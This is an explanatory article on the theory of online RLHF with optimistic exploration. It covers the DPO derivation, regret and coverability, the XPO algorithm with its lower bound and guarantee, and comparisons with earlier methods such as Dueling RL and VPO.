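# Online RLHF with optimistic exploration, and its guarantees compared with offline preference learning

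## Learning from comparisons: the objective, the data and the meaning of regret

Preference learning is a stage of language model training in which the model learns from judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better. It usually comes after pre-training on a large body of text and fine-tuning on written examples. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is used to train assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Preference learning is offline if all the judgements are collected before training starts, and online if people or other models judge responses that the model produces during training. Optimistic exploration adds a term to the online training objective that favours responses whose quality is still uncertain, so that the model produces them and receives judgements on them.

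Researchers disagree about whether training needs that extra term, and some doubt that it needs online data at all. Much of the disagreement is mathematical and depends on a few definitions.

### A comparison and the reward behind it

A comparison consists of a prompt x, two responses y₁ and y₂, and a label that records which response the judge preferred. The usual reason for working with pairs is that people struggle to give a response an accurate absolute score but find it easier to choose between two (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, *RLHF Workflow*, 2024).

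To get from choices to a quantity that training can maximise, nearly all the theory uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward r(x,y), and that the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference of two rewards:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the sigmoid. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time, and a response that is better by 1 wins about 73% of the time. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes nothing, so comparisons can identify only differences in reward. Large differences are hard to measure. A response that is worse by 5 still wins about once in 150 comparisons, and one that is worse by 6 about once in 400, so telling them apart takes many labels. For this reason, the reward range R_max, the largest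 difference in reward between two responses, appears in many of the guarantees, often in an exponent.

The Bradley-Terry model also rules out cycles, in which judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Dong and colleagues call the model a useful approximation that may miss part of human preference, and one of their measurements is consistent with this. They trained a Bradley-Terry reward model, which scores each response separately, and a pairwise model, which reads both responses and predicts the winner, from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and the same data. On the reasoning part of a standard test, the pairwise model was right 94.7% of the time and the reward model 86.4%, though the reward model was slightly ahead on ordinary chat. The two models also differ in how they take in text, so the Bradley-Terry assumption may not explain the whole gap.

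### The regularised reward, its optimum and the DPO loss

A policy π is a language model seen as a rule that gives each response y a probability π(y|x) for each prompt x. Training searches a policy class Π, typically all the models that one architecture can express as its weights vary. The reference policy π_ref is the model before preference training. The aim is to maximise the regularised reward:

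J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here the prompts come from a fixed distribution and the responses from π. The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π shifts weight to responses that the reference policy rarely gives. The KL coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises that shift. One practical reason for the penalty is that a model trained only to maximise a safety reward would tend to refuse every question, as Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) remark in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*.

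The best policy under this objective has a closed form, and the derivation is short. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start by writing both terms as one average over responses from π:

J(π) = −β · E[ log( π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)) ) ]

The expression under the fraction bar is not a probability distribution, because it does not sum to one over responses. Dividing it by its sum, Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β), makes it one. Call the result π*:

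π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective then becomes

J(π) = E[β log Z(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum if Π contains it. This condition is a form of realizability, the assumption that the class searched contains the true optimum or the true reward function. The last formula also gives the exact shortfall of any other policy as β times its KL divergence from π*.

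The optimal policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by exp(r/β). An advantage of 1 in reward multiplies the odds of a response by about 2.7 when β = 1, and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1, the default used by Rafailov and colleagues.

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, since the sum runs over every possible text. The older two-stage recipe avoids the problem by fitting a reward model to the comparisons and then improving the policy against it with reinforcement learning, usually with an algorithm known as PPO. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes a shorter route. Solving the formula for the reward gives

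r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the Z(x) terms cancel. Putting a trainable policy π in the place of π* and maximising the likelihood of the observed labels gives the DPO loss, summed over comparisons in which y_w won and y_l lost:

L(π) = −Σ log σ( β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) )

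Each training step raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, most strongly for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. The loss has terms only for responses in the dataset, so it affects all other responses only through the network's shared weights and the requirement that probabilities sum to one.

### Offline, iterative and online data

In offline learning, all the comparisons are collected before training begins. In the DPO recipe, people label pairs of responses drawn from the reference policy, and the policy is then trained to minimise the loss on those labels. In practice, many projects reuse public datasets whose responses came from other models. Using a fixed dataset is a problem because the policy changes during training. Dong and colleagues cite an Anthropic measurement in which the average ratio of a response's probability under the trained policy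 to its probability under the initial one exceeded e²⁵, or about 70 billion.

Iterative learning collects comparisons in batches. In the protocol of Xiong and colleagues, each round first updates a pair of policies on all the data so far. It then draws a batch of prompts, takes one response to each prompt from each policy, obtains the labels and adds them to the dataset. Anthropic and Meta ran such cycles roughly once a week with human labellers. For Llama 2, Meta began with about 1.5 million existing comparisons and added about 1.4 million new ones. Fully online learning differs from iterative learning only in degree, since its batch is a single pair or the few pairs in one training step.

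Whether the data are on-policy is separate from whether the method is online, as Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*. Data are on-policy if the responses used for an update come from the current policy, and off-policy if they come from any other source, including earlier versions of the same model. A dataset drawn from π_ref is therefore on-policy only at the first step. An online method can be partly off-policy too, for instance when it keeps training on pairs from earlier rounds.

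Human judgement during training is expensive, so in most online experiments a model labels the new responses. Guo and colleagues had a large language model, PaLM 2-L, choose between responses from a much smaller one; on three tasks it agreed with human raters about 71% of the time. Dong and colleagues trained a preference model on public comparisons and used it to label the new responses. To make the test fair, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, trained their online labeller on the same comparisons that the offline method used. The online runs therefore had new responses but no new human information. The same is true of the standard two-stage recipe, which Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, count as online because the policy generates new responses, even though the reward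 model that scores them is trained on a fixed dataset. Proofs about online exploration usually make the stronger assumption that every new label comes from the true Bradley-Terry probabilities.

### Regret and optimism

The theory judges an online method by its regret, the total shortfall of the policies it used against the best policy over T rounds:

Reg(T) = [J(π*) − J(π₁)] + [J(π*) − J(π₂)] + … + [J(π*) − J(π_T)]

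Each round involves two responses, but *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) follows a common convention and measures regret only for the policy that generated one of them. The method can therefore draw the comparison response from whichever source is most informative. According to *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), one line of work switched to a different definition, "preference regret", to avoid the exponential dependence on R_max.

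People who train language models mostly care about the final model and much less about the total shortfall along the way. A regret bound nevertheless yields a good final model, because the best of T policies cannot be worse than their average:

smallest shortfall among π₁, …, π_T ≤ Reg(T)/T

Suppose a proof guarantees that Reg(T) is at most 10√T. After 10,000 rounds the total shortfall is at most 1,000, so at least one policy is within 0.1 of the optimum. There are two standard ways to find such a policy. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) selects the best policy with validation data. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022), which studies general reinforcement learning, uses the policy from a round chosen at random. The expected shortfall of that policy equals the average over the T rounds.

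The sample complexity of a method is the number of comparisons it needs to come within ε of the optimum. Regret that grows like √T gives a sample complexity proportional to 1/ε², so halving the error takes four times the data. Regret that grows only like log T gives a sample complexity of roughly 1/ε. Low sample complexity does not imply low regret, because a method may try many bad responses while learning and still end with an excellent policy.

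Optimism is a rule for keeping regret low, and a two-option bandit shows how it works. Option A pays 0.5 on average, and the learner has tried it 100 times. Option B pays 1 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, but it paid nothing on its only trial so far. A learner that always takes the option with the best observed average will keep choosing A, with an average regret of 0.3 per round. An optimistic learner adds an exploration bonus to each average, which shrinks with the number n of trials, say 1/√n. Option A then scores 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 and option B scores 0 + 1 = 1, so the learner tries B again and soon discovers its value. If B had averaged only 0.2, its score would have dropped below 0.6 after about seven trials and the learner would have gone back to A. An optimistic estimate therefore either leads to the reward or is corrected with little regret. Nobody can keep a count for each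 response of a language model, so the bonus has to enter the training loss in some other form, as it does in exploratory preference optimization, a variant of DPO.

The KL penalty keeps the optimal policy from always choosing the same option. If the reference policy chooses A and B equally often, the optimal policy for the mistaken reward estimates of 0.5 for A and 0 for B still picks B 38% of the time when β = 1. Those samples of B will correct the estimates without any exploration bonus. Relying only on the policy's own randomness to find new responses during online sampling is called passive exploration. With β = 0.1, however, the optimal policy for the same estimates picks B only 0.7% of the time.

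### Coverage and coverability

Coverage describes how much probability the data-collecting policy μ gives to the responses that matter. The usual measure for a policy π is the largest value of the density ratio π(y|x)/μ(y|x) over prompts x and responses y. If that value is 10, π gives some response ten times as often as μ does. An error in the estimated reward of that response then counts ten times as much in π's average reward for that prompt as in μ's.

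Single-policy coverage requires a small ratio for one policy, usually π*, while all-policy coverage, which Song and colleagues call global coverage, requires it for every policy in Π. Global coverage holds if the reference policy gives every possible response a probability of at least 1/C. Since probabilities sum to one, C is then at least the number of possible responses. For texts of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, that is about 10⁴⁵⁰, so global coverage can be realistic only for a policy class with considerable structure. Song and colleagues also define an intermediate condition, which bounds the ratio only for policies within a given KL divergence of π_ref. That bound is always finite, but they show it can be exponentially large.

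Coverability measures how good all-policy coverage could be if the data distribution could be chosen freely. It is the smallest value, over all distributions μ, of the largest ratio π(y|x)/μ(y|x) for any policy in Π and any response. Xie and colleagues introduced it in 2022 and proved that, for a single prompt, it equals the sum over responses of the highest probability that any policy in Π gives each response. This sum is close to 1 when the policies overlap heavily and approaches the number of policies when each concentrates on a different response.

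In the same paper, Xie and colleagues proved that an existing algorithm that explores optimistically has regret of order √(C_cov · T), up to other factors, where C_cov is the coverability. The ideal data distribution only has to exist, and the algorithm never has to find it. The proof assumes that the functions used to estimate value are rich enough, a condition stronger than realizability. Such a result could not rest on the existence of a distribution that covers only the optimal policy. Every problem has one, because π* covers itself perfectly, so this condition cannot separate easy problems from hard ones.

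### A rare good response

In an example with one prompt, one good response has reward 1 and all others have reward 0. The reference policy gives the good response probability 0.001. The closed form then gives the following values.

| | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the good response under π* | about 0.003 | about 0.96 |
| Regularised reward of π* | 0.0017 | 0.314 |
| Regularised reward of π_ref | 0.001 | 0.001 |
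| Density ratio of π* to π_ref at the good response | 2.7 | 957 |

With β = 1 the penalty keeps the best policy so close to the reference policy that there is almost nothing to learn. The best policy gives the good response nearly every time when β = 0.1.

If we draw 100 pairs from the reference policy, the chance that none of the 200 responses is the good one is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 0.82. In that case every label is a 50/50 random choice between two worthless responses, and the DPO loss contains no information about the good one. It takes about 1,500 pairs to have a 95% chance of seeing the good response at least once, and it still loses 27% of its comparisons with worthless responses. Sampling online does not help at first, because a policy that is still close to π_ref will miss the good response about as often in the next 100 pairs.

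Coverability depends on which other policies are in the class. If Π contains only π_ref and the optimal policy for β = 0.1, the sum of highest probabilities is 0.999 + 0.957, just under 2, even though the reference policy's density ratio is 957. An algorithm that tries both policies will quickly find the better one. Now suppose there are 1,000 responses, each with probability 0.001 under π_ref, and that for each of them Π contains the policy that would be optimal if that response were the good one. The sum is then 1,000 × 0.957 = 957, the same as the reference policy's density ratio. Deliberate exploration has to try the responses one by one in this class, because any of them might be the good one and ruling one out doesn't help identify which of the rest is good.

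### Three positions

Advocates of optimism hold that training needs deliberate exploration whenever the reference policy rarely produces the best responses. Xie and colleagues (2024) argue that passive exploration can then require exponentially many comparisons, while adding an exploration bonus reduces the number to one that depends on coverability.

Advocates of plain online sampling argue that the KL penalty already keeps the policy random enough for learning. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) cites a proof by Wu and colleagues that sampling from the current best estimate achieves regret of order log T, the same order as that of methods with explicit confidence bounds.

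Advocates of offline learning argue that new comparisons are unnecessary when the existing data cover good responses. Xiong and colleagues prove that a pessimistic method, which lowers the estimated reward of poorly covered responses, can perform nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well.

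## The case for optimism: exploratory preference optimization and its guarantee

Xie and colleagues start from the observation that judging a response is often easier than producing it. People can check a proof, or run a program, that they could not have written, so a model that keeps proposing new responses and receiving labels on them could in principle go beyond what its trainers can write. The obstacle is the number of labels needed, because a model that merely samples from its current distribution will rarely produce a new and correct proof by chance.

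They back this argument with a lower bound on the number of rounds that online DPO can need, and with a guarantee for exploratory preference optimization (XPO), which adds one term to the DPO loss. The ICLR 2025 version of their paper is purely theoretical. It leaves out the preprint's small experiment and adds a theorem about training in large batches.

### How online DPO gets stuck

Xie and colleagues analyse a form of online DPO in which each round draws both responses from the current policy, adds the labelled pair to the dataset and refits the policy to all the pairs so far. Their counterexample has one prompt and two possible responses, a with reward 1 and b with reward ½. The reference policy π_ref produces a with probability ε = exp(−1/(8β)) and b otherwise. The policy class contains only π_ref and the optimal policy π*, which produces a almost every time.

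Suppose both responses in the first round are b. Because they are identical, the two log-ratios in the DPO loss cancel, and the pair adds log 2 to the loss of both π_ref and π*. The data therefore don't distinguish the two policies, so DPO can return π_ref and the next round starts from the same position. A round produces two copies of b with probability (1 − ε)², which is at least 1 − 2ε. The probability that this happens in all of the first T rounds is at least 1/4 for any T up to 1/(2ε) = ½·exp(1/(8β)). During those rounds, the policy's regularised reward is at least 1/8 below the optimum. The result holds for every β below about 0.087.

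The formulas of the construction give these values:

| | β = 0.04 | β = 0.02 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the better response under π_ref | 0.044 | 0.0019 | 0.0000037 |
| Rounds for which online DPO can stay stuck | 11 | about 260 | about 134,000 |
| Shortfall of π_ref in regularised reward | 0.353 | 0.374 | 0.375 |
| Density ratio of π* to π_ref at the better response | 23 | 518 | about 268,000 |
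| Coverability of the class | 1.96 | 1.998 | just under 2 |

The number of rounds is half the inverse of the better response's probability under π_ref. It is exponential in 1/β because the KL penalty grows only logarithmically as a response becomes rarer. A policy that always gives a response with reference probability ε incurs a penalty of β log(1/ε), which is 1/8 in this construction, compared with a reward gain of ½. With a smaller β, much rarer responses become worth producing, and the optimal policy can depend on one that π_ref almost never gives. The bound therefore describes an unfavourable reference policy. A small β does no harm if π_ref already produces the good responses fairly often.

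The exponential's practical importance depends on β. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) reports that the best values for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, were around 0.01 and 0.02. At DPO's default of 0.1, the result does not apply to this pair of rewards. But β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards. Multiplying β and all the rewards by five leaves π* unchanged, and the argument does not use the labels, so a reward gap of 2.5 at β = 0.1 again allows 260 wasted rounds.

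On-policy sampling does not help here because the current policy is still π_ref, so every pair is already on-policy. Xie and colleagues distinguish this failure from offline DPO's weakness in experiments, which several groups attribute to a lack of on-policy data. Their argument covers iterative DPO and also offline DPO, since offline DPO's pairs come from π_ref.

The proof assumes that DPO picks the worse of two policies with exactly the same loss. A tie-breaking rule that picked the other would solve the problem in the first round. The assumption is still reasonable, because two identical responses give a gradient of zero, so gradient training that starts at π_ref stays there.

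Online DPO can also fail when the reference policy is less lopsided than in this example. Another construction in the paper works for any reference policy over K responses, where K lies between 4 and exp(1/(8β)). It gives reward 1 to the response that π_ref produces least often and reward 0 to all the others. Online DPO can then stay at least 1/8 short of the optimum for K/2 rounds. For example, if π_ref chooses uniformly among 500 responses and β = 0.02, this can last 250 rounds. Most pairs now contain two different responses with reward 0, but π* and π_ref give the same odds between them, so the labels on these pairs still don't help distinguish the two policies.

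### The XPO algorithm

XPO takes as input the number of rounds T, the KL coefficient β and an optimism coefficient α. It starts with π₁ = π_ref and an empty dataset. Each round t has three steps.

1. Draw a prompt x_t, a response y_t from the current policy π_t, and a comparison response y′_t from π_ref.
2. Obtain a label for the pair and add it to the dataset.
3. Choose as π_{t+1} the policy in Π that minimises L_t(π) + α · [log π(y′₁|x₁) + … + log π(y′_t|x_t)], where L_t is the DPO loss over all t pairs.

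After the last round, XPO returns the best of the policies it has produced.

With α = 0 this is online DPO, except that the comparison response comes from π_ref. The added sum, the exploration bonus, falls when π gives the comparison responses less probability, so minimising it moves probability away from what the reference policy typically produces. The bonus does not depend on the labels, so it treats winning and losing comparison responses alike. The DPO loss counteracts this where the labels show that a comparison response is good.

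In the two-response problem with β = 0.02, suppose again that the first pair consists of two copies of b. π_ref and π* both have a DPO loss of log 2, but the log-probability of b is −0.002 under π_ref and −18.75 under π*. Any positive α breaks the tie in favour of π*, and the next round compares a with b.

If α is too large, XPO can fail to settle on the optimal policy, as a small change to the example shows. Suppose that a and b are equally good, so that π_ref is already optimal. XPO will still try the other policy first. That policy implies that a wins 62% of its comparisons with b, but a actually wins half. This error adds about 0.031 per comparison to the policy's DPO loss, on average, while the bonus favours the policy by 18.75α per round. XPO will therefore return to π_ref and stay there only if α is below roughly 0.0016. The theorem sets α proportional to β and, up to a logarithmic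 factor, to 1/√T, so α falls below such a threshold once T is large enough.

### Why a lower log-probability amounts to optimism

The bonus contains no estimate of uncertainty and no reward, so it is not obvious that it has anything to do with optimism. The connection comes from the identity behind DPO, rearranged:

β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = r(x,y) − V*(x)

Here V*(x) = β log Z(x) is the regularised reward that π* achieves on prompt x, and it is the same for every response. If we know π* and the reward of a single response, we can therefore calculate the best achievable value, even from a bad response that π* would almost never give.

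Any other policy π in the class is the optimal policy for some other reward function. If that function agrees with the true reward on the comparison response y′, the best achievable value under it is

V_π(x) = r(x,y′) − β log(π(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x))

The only part of this expression that depends on π is −β log π(y′|x), so lowering the log-probability of y′ raises the value. For example, if a policy gives y′ a tenth of its reference probability, the best achievable value it implies is β log 10, or about 2.3β, above the reward of y′. Among policies that fit the labels about equally well, XPO selects the one that implies the highest achievable value. This is optimism in the usual sense of acting on the most favourable estimate that the data allow.

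The bonus is also related to the KL penalty. The average of −log π(y′|x) over comparison responses equals KL(π_ref ‖ π) plus a constant, while the penalty uses the opposite direction, KL(π ‖ π_ref). The bonus is therefore large when π assigns very low probability to responses that are common under π_ref.

Xie and colleagues prove the identity for individual tokens, extending an observation that Rafailov and others made about DPO in 2024. They treat text generation as a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential decisions. The state s is the prompt together with the tokens so far, and the action a is the next token. Let V*(s) be the highest regularised reward still attainable from state s, and Q*(s,a) the highest still attainable after adding token a. At every step the optimal policy satisfies

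β log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s)

Q*(s,a) is the immediate reward plus V* of the next state. If we add up the equations for all the tokens in a response, V* of each intermediate state cancels, leaving the total reward minus V* of the prompt, as before. For a policy other than π*, the sum has extra terms called Bellman errors. Each is the gap between the value the policy implies for a token and the immediate reward plus the value the policy implies for the next state. Minimising the DPO loss reduces these errors indirectly, so DPO approximates Q* without representing it, which the paper calls implicit Q*-approximation.

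The cancellation works only if the state and the token determine the next state. Text generation meets this condition because the next state is the old text with one more token. If chance affected the next state, V* of the state that followed would differ from the average that enters Q*, and the identity would fail for individual responses. Determinism also removes the need for two independent draws of the next state, which reinforcement learning normally requires to estimate a squared Bellman error.

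### The guarantee

The theorem makes four assumptions. Π contains π* (realizability). Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. Transitions are deterministic, although the learner need not know them. Finally, density ratios are bounded, so that β·|log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))| is at most some number V_max for every policy in Π and every response. This last condition is loose when β is small. With V_max = 1 and β = 0.02, it allows a policy to give a response up to e⁵⁰ (about 5 × 10²¹) times its reference probability.

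Under these assumptions, the policy π̂ that XPO returns satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ c · (V_max + R_max) · exp(2R_max) · √( C_cov · log(|Π|T/δ) · log²T / T )

where c is a fixed constant and |Π| is the number of policies in the class. The shortfall shrinks like 1/√T, apart from logarithms, so the number of comparisons needed for an error of ε is proportional to C_cov · log|Π| / ε².

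The factor log|Π| appears because a larger set of policies is more likely to contain a wrong one that fits the labels by luck. Squaring the number of policies only doubles the data required. Xie and colleagues state the result for finite classes and note that standard arguments extend it to infinite ones.

The factor exp(2R_max) reflects how hard it is to infer large reward differences from win rates. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, describe the reward error as roughly the win-probability error divided by the sigmoid's slope. At a reward difference of R_max, that slope is about exp(−R_max). The exponent in the theorem is twice as large because the proof also has to handle policies whose implied reward differences exceed R_max. The corresponding factor in the number of comparisons is exp(4R_max), which is about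 55 for R_max = 1, 3,000 for R_max = 2 and 490 million for R_max = 5. Chen and colleagues later proved a bound for a different optimistic method that grows only like the seventh power of R_max, so Xie and colleagues overstated the case when they called the exponential dependence an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model.

The bound has no factor of exp(1/β), which is XPO's main advantage over online DPO. In the two-response problem, coverability stays below 2 however small β is, so XPO's bound barely changes as β falls, while the number of rounds that online DPO may need grows exponentially. Letting β shrink towards zero as T grows turns the theorem into a guarantee about reward without the KL penalty.

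The theorem is much more informative about growth rates than about actual numbers of comparisons. With c = 1, R_max = 1 and δ = 0.05, its bound for the two-response problem falls below 1/8 only after about 100 million rounds, although XPO usually finds the better response in the second round.

Refitting a language model after every comparison would be impractical, so the large-batch theorem covers a version of XPO that collects K pairs before each update. The error then has an additional term, proportional to V_max · C_cov / T, that does not shrink as K grows. To reach an error of ε, XPO needs on the order of V_max · C_cov / ε updates instead of a number proportional to 1/ε². That is far fewer, but still many more than the three rounds in the preprint's experiment unless coverability is very small or the target error is large.

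### How the proof works

The proof has to connect two things: how well a policy predicts labels on data already collected, and how far it falls short of the optimum. Define the error of a policy's implicit reward as

e_π(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x,y)

The regularised reward J(π) is minus the average of e_π over the policy's own responses. For π*, the identity shows that e equals −V*(x) for every response. Its average is therefore the same whichever policy supplies the responses, and we can take the average over responses from π_ref. Adding and subtracting the average of e_π over the same responses gives the regret decomposition:

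J(π*) − J(π) = β · E_ref[log π − log π*] + ( E_π[e_π] − E_ref[e_π] )

E_ref and E_π are averages over responses from π_ref and π. The optimism term (the part with the logarithms) is positive only if π gives the reference responses a higher average log-probability than π* does, which means π is less optimistic than the truth warrants. The prediction term (the part in brackets) measures π's error in predicting the difference in reward between its own responses and those of π_ref.

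In the lower bound, when online DPO is stuck at π_ref, the prediction term of this decomposition is zero because the policy's responses are the reference responses. The whole shortfall of 0.374 at β = 0.02 comes from the optimism term, so fitting the available labels better cannot reduce it.

XPO controls the optimism term by choosing the policy that minimizes its objective. Since π* is in the class, the chosen policy's objective is no higher than that of π*. A concentration argument, which bounds the effect of random labels, then shows that a policy with wrong predictions on past pairs will almost certainly have a higher DPO loss than π*, up to a margin of order log(|Π|/δ). Together, these facts imply that α times the accumulated lack of optimism, plus the accumulated squared error on past pairs, is at most of order log(|Π|/δ), apart from a smaller term for chance variation in the comparison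 responses. A policy can offset a poor fit by being more optimistic than π*, but only to the extent that α allows. Converting errors in win probabilities to errors in reward differences introduces the factor exp(2R_max).

The prediction term concerns responses from the new policy, but the data came from earlier policies. Coverability lets us relate the two. Let μ be the distribution that covers the class best, so that no policy in Π gives a response y probability greater than C_cov · μ(y). We call a response unfamiliar until the policies so far have given it a combined probability of at least C_cov · μ(y). While it is unfamiliar, the policies can give it a combined probability of at most 2 · C_cov · μ(y), because the last of them can overshoot the threshold by at most C_cov · μ(y). Summing over all responses gives 2 · C_cov, so unfamiliar responses account for at most 2 · C_cov rounds' worth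 of sampling, however long training lasts. In the two-response problem, this limit is four rounds.

Once a response is familiar, the past data contain it often enough that a large error on it would have shown up in the DPO loss. The ratio of its probability in the new round to its accumulated probability behaves like the terms of the series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, whose sum up to T grows only like log T. With a suitable α, the total shortfall over T rounds is then of order √(C_cov · T · log|Π|), up to the factors already described, and dividing by T gives the theorem.

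The argument requires comparison responses from a fixed source. Each data point is a pair, so in principle the past data would have to cover pairs of responses. If y′ always comes from π_ref, its probability cancels when we compare new pairs with old ones, and only the learner's response has to be covered. Xie and colleagues also give a version of XPO that draws comparison responses from a mixture of all past policies, but they derive the coverability bound only for a fixed source. They note that drawing both responses from the current policy can make the algorithm fail to explore, even if π_ref covers the good responses well. However, Li and Yan prove that comparing against π_ref can waste a number of rounds exponential in the reward range.

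### Coverability and "general" policy classes

Coverability is at most the worst density ratio between a policy in Π and π_ref, because it is the minimum of this ratio over all data distributions, and π_ref is one of them. It can be far smaller. In the table, making the better response rarer under π_ref raises the density ratio from 23 to 268,000, but coverability stays just below 2 because the class still contains only two policies.

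On this basis, Xie and colleagues describe their theorem as a strict improvement on earlier guarantees for offline learning and passive exploration. The claim is fair for guarantees that require π_ref to cover every policy in the class, but guarantees that require it to cover only π* are harder to compare. Suppose Π contains 1,000 policies, each concentrated on a different response, and π_ref already gives the best response half the time. Coverability is then close to 1,000, while the density ratio of π* to π_ref is at most 2. An offline method whose bound depends only on coverage of π* would have the better guarantee.

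The theorem allows general function approximation, meaning that the policy class Π may have any form, including that of a neural network, and the proof does not rely on a fixed list of features. But it does not guarantee fast learning in every class. If Π contains all possible policies over N responses, coverability is N, which is enormous for texts of realistic length. The factor log|Π| can also be a problem. Counting every possible setting of the weights in an 8-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights gives log|Π| ≈ 90 billion, whereas Meta had about 3 million comparisons for Llama 2. The theorem is useful for language models only if their effective complexity is much lower than this count suggests. It also assumes that each round finds the exact minimum of the objective, which may be hard because the bonus makes the objective non-convex.

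A more general form of the theorem replaces coverability with the sequential extrapolation coefficient, which sums, over the rounds, how large a policy's error can be on its own new responses relative to its error on all earlier data. The coefficient is at most coverability times a factor of order log T, and in some classes it is much smaller. If rewards are linear in d known features and a response has H steps, it is about d · H, regardless of how many responses exist. XPO's guarantee therefore extends to the linear problems studied in most earlier theory.

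### Earlier methods with guarantees

Several earlier methods also explored optimistically and had proven guarantees. Most maintain a confidence set of all the reward or preference functions that the labels have not yet ruled out, and search that set for promising policies.

Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, assume that the reward of a whole response is a linear function of d known features. Their method estimates the d weights by maximum likelihood and keeps as candidates all weight vectors close to the estimate, with a tighter margin in directions with more data. They prove that regret grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors. Because the reward is linear, a short matrix formula describes this confidence set. Nothing comparable exists for a language model, which has no fixed list of features because its internal representations change during training.

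Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, removed the restriction to linear models. They also dropped the Bradley-Terry assumption and required only that some policy wins at least half its comparisons against every other policy. Their regret bound again grows like the square root of the number of rounds. It also depends on the eluder dimension of the class of preference functions, which is the length of the longest sequence of examples in which, at each step, two functions can nearly agree on all the earlier examples and yet differ on the next. Nobody knows how to run the method on a neural network with billions of weights, because it requires finding the two preference functions in the confidence set that disagree most about a pair of responses, and then searching all near-optimal policies for the pair with the greatest uncertainty.

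Ye and co-authors (2024) study a setting closer to language models, treating a whole response as a single action. They prove a guarantee for general classes, with a complexity measure that matches the sequential extrapolation coefficient in that setting. According to Xie and colleagues, the method requires solving a complicated optimisation problem, and the experiments used a heuristic only loosely inspired by the theory. Those experiments evaluated reward models but no trained language model.

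The method of Xiong and colleagues (2023) has been classified in two ways. Xie and colleagues call it passive exploration that needs good coverage from π_ref, while Chen, Chen and colleagues call it active exploration that relies on an intractable optimisation step. Both groups say that Xiong and colleagues' experiments used a heuristic without a proof, which Xie and colleagues identify as sampling several responses and comparing the best with the worst.

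A confidence-set method would maximise the implied value among all policies whose loss is close to the minimum. XPO avoids this search by turning the constraint into a penalty. It adds the loss and the bonus, with α setting the balance, to form a single differentiable objective that standard training software can handle.

### Whose responses the bound counts

XPO and earlier methods define regret differently, so their guarantees are not fully comparable. XPO's theorem covers only the policies that generate y_t. The other half of the responses come from π_ref, which never improves. In the two-response problem at β = 0.02, π_ref falls short by 0.374 in every round. Even if XPO found π* immediately, the average shortfall of the two responses would never drop below 0.187, and the total would grow in proportion to T.

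Pacchiano and colleagues average the two policies' shortfalls in each round. Chen, Zhong and colleagues add the two shortfalls, measuring each by how far the optimal policy's win rate against that policy exceeds one half. Under either definition, XPO has linear regret whenever the reference policy is worse than the optimal one. The older methods achieve regret of order √T, which is possible only because both of their policies improve.

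For a developer who pays annotators and cares only about the final model, the quality of the comparison responses doesn't matter in itself. It does matter if the labels come from users of a live product, because half of the responses they read would still come from the untrained reference policy at the end of the run.

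## Other optimistic methods, and the problem of which responses to compare

XPO compares each new response with one from the reference policy. Other optimistic methods add almost the same bonus to the DPO loss but choose their response pairs differently. Li and Yan have since proved that a poor choice of pairs can make the bonus useless for an exponentially long time.

### VPO and the free constant in the reward

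Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, apply optimism to the reward function. Their method, VPO, fits a reward function r to all the labels so far by minimising

L(r) − α · J*(r)

Here L(r) is the negative log-likelihood of the labels under the Bradley-Terry model, and J*(r) is the regularised reward that the best policy would achieve if r were the true reward. The J*(r) term biases the fit towards reward functions for which this value is high. The optimal policy for the fitted r then generates both responses in the next pair, and the cycle repeats.

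This objective has a flaw because comparisons identify only differences in reward. Adding 100 to the reward of every response leaves L(r) unchanged and raises J*(r) by 100, so the learner could increase the bonus without limit and without exploring anything. Cen and colleagues prevent this by searching only reward functions whose average is zero under a calibration policy π_cal, a fixed distribution over responses. J*(r) then measures how far the best policy could improve on π_cal.

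The constraint also makes the bonus easy to compute. VPO relies on the same identity as XPO: if π_r is the optimal policy for r, then β log(π_r/π_ref) equals r minus the best achievable value. Averaging both sides over responses from π_cal removes r, which leaves

J*(r) = −β · E_cal[ log π_r(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) ]

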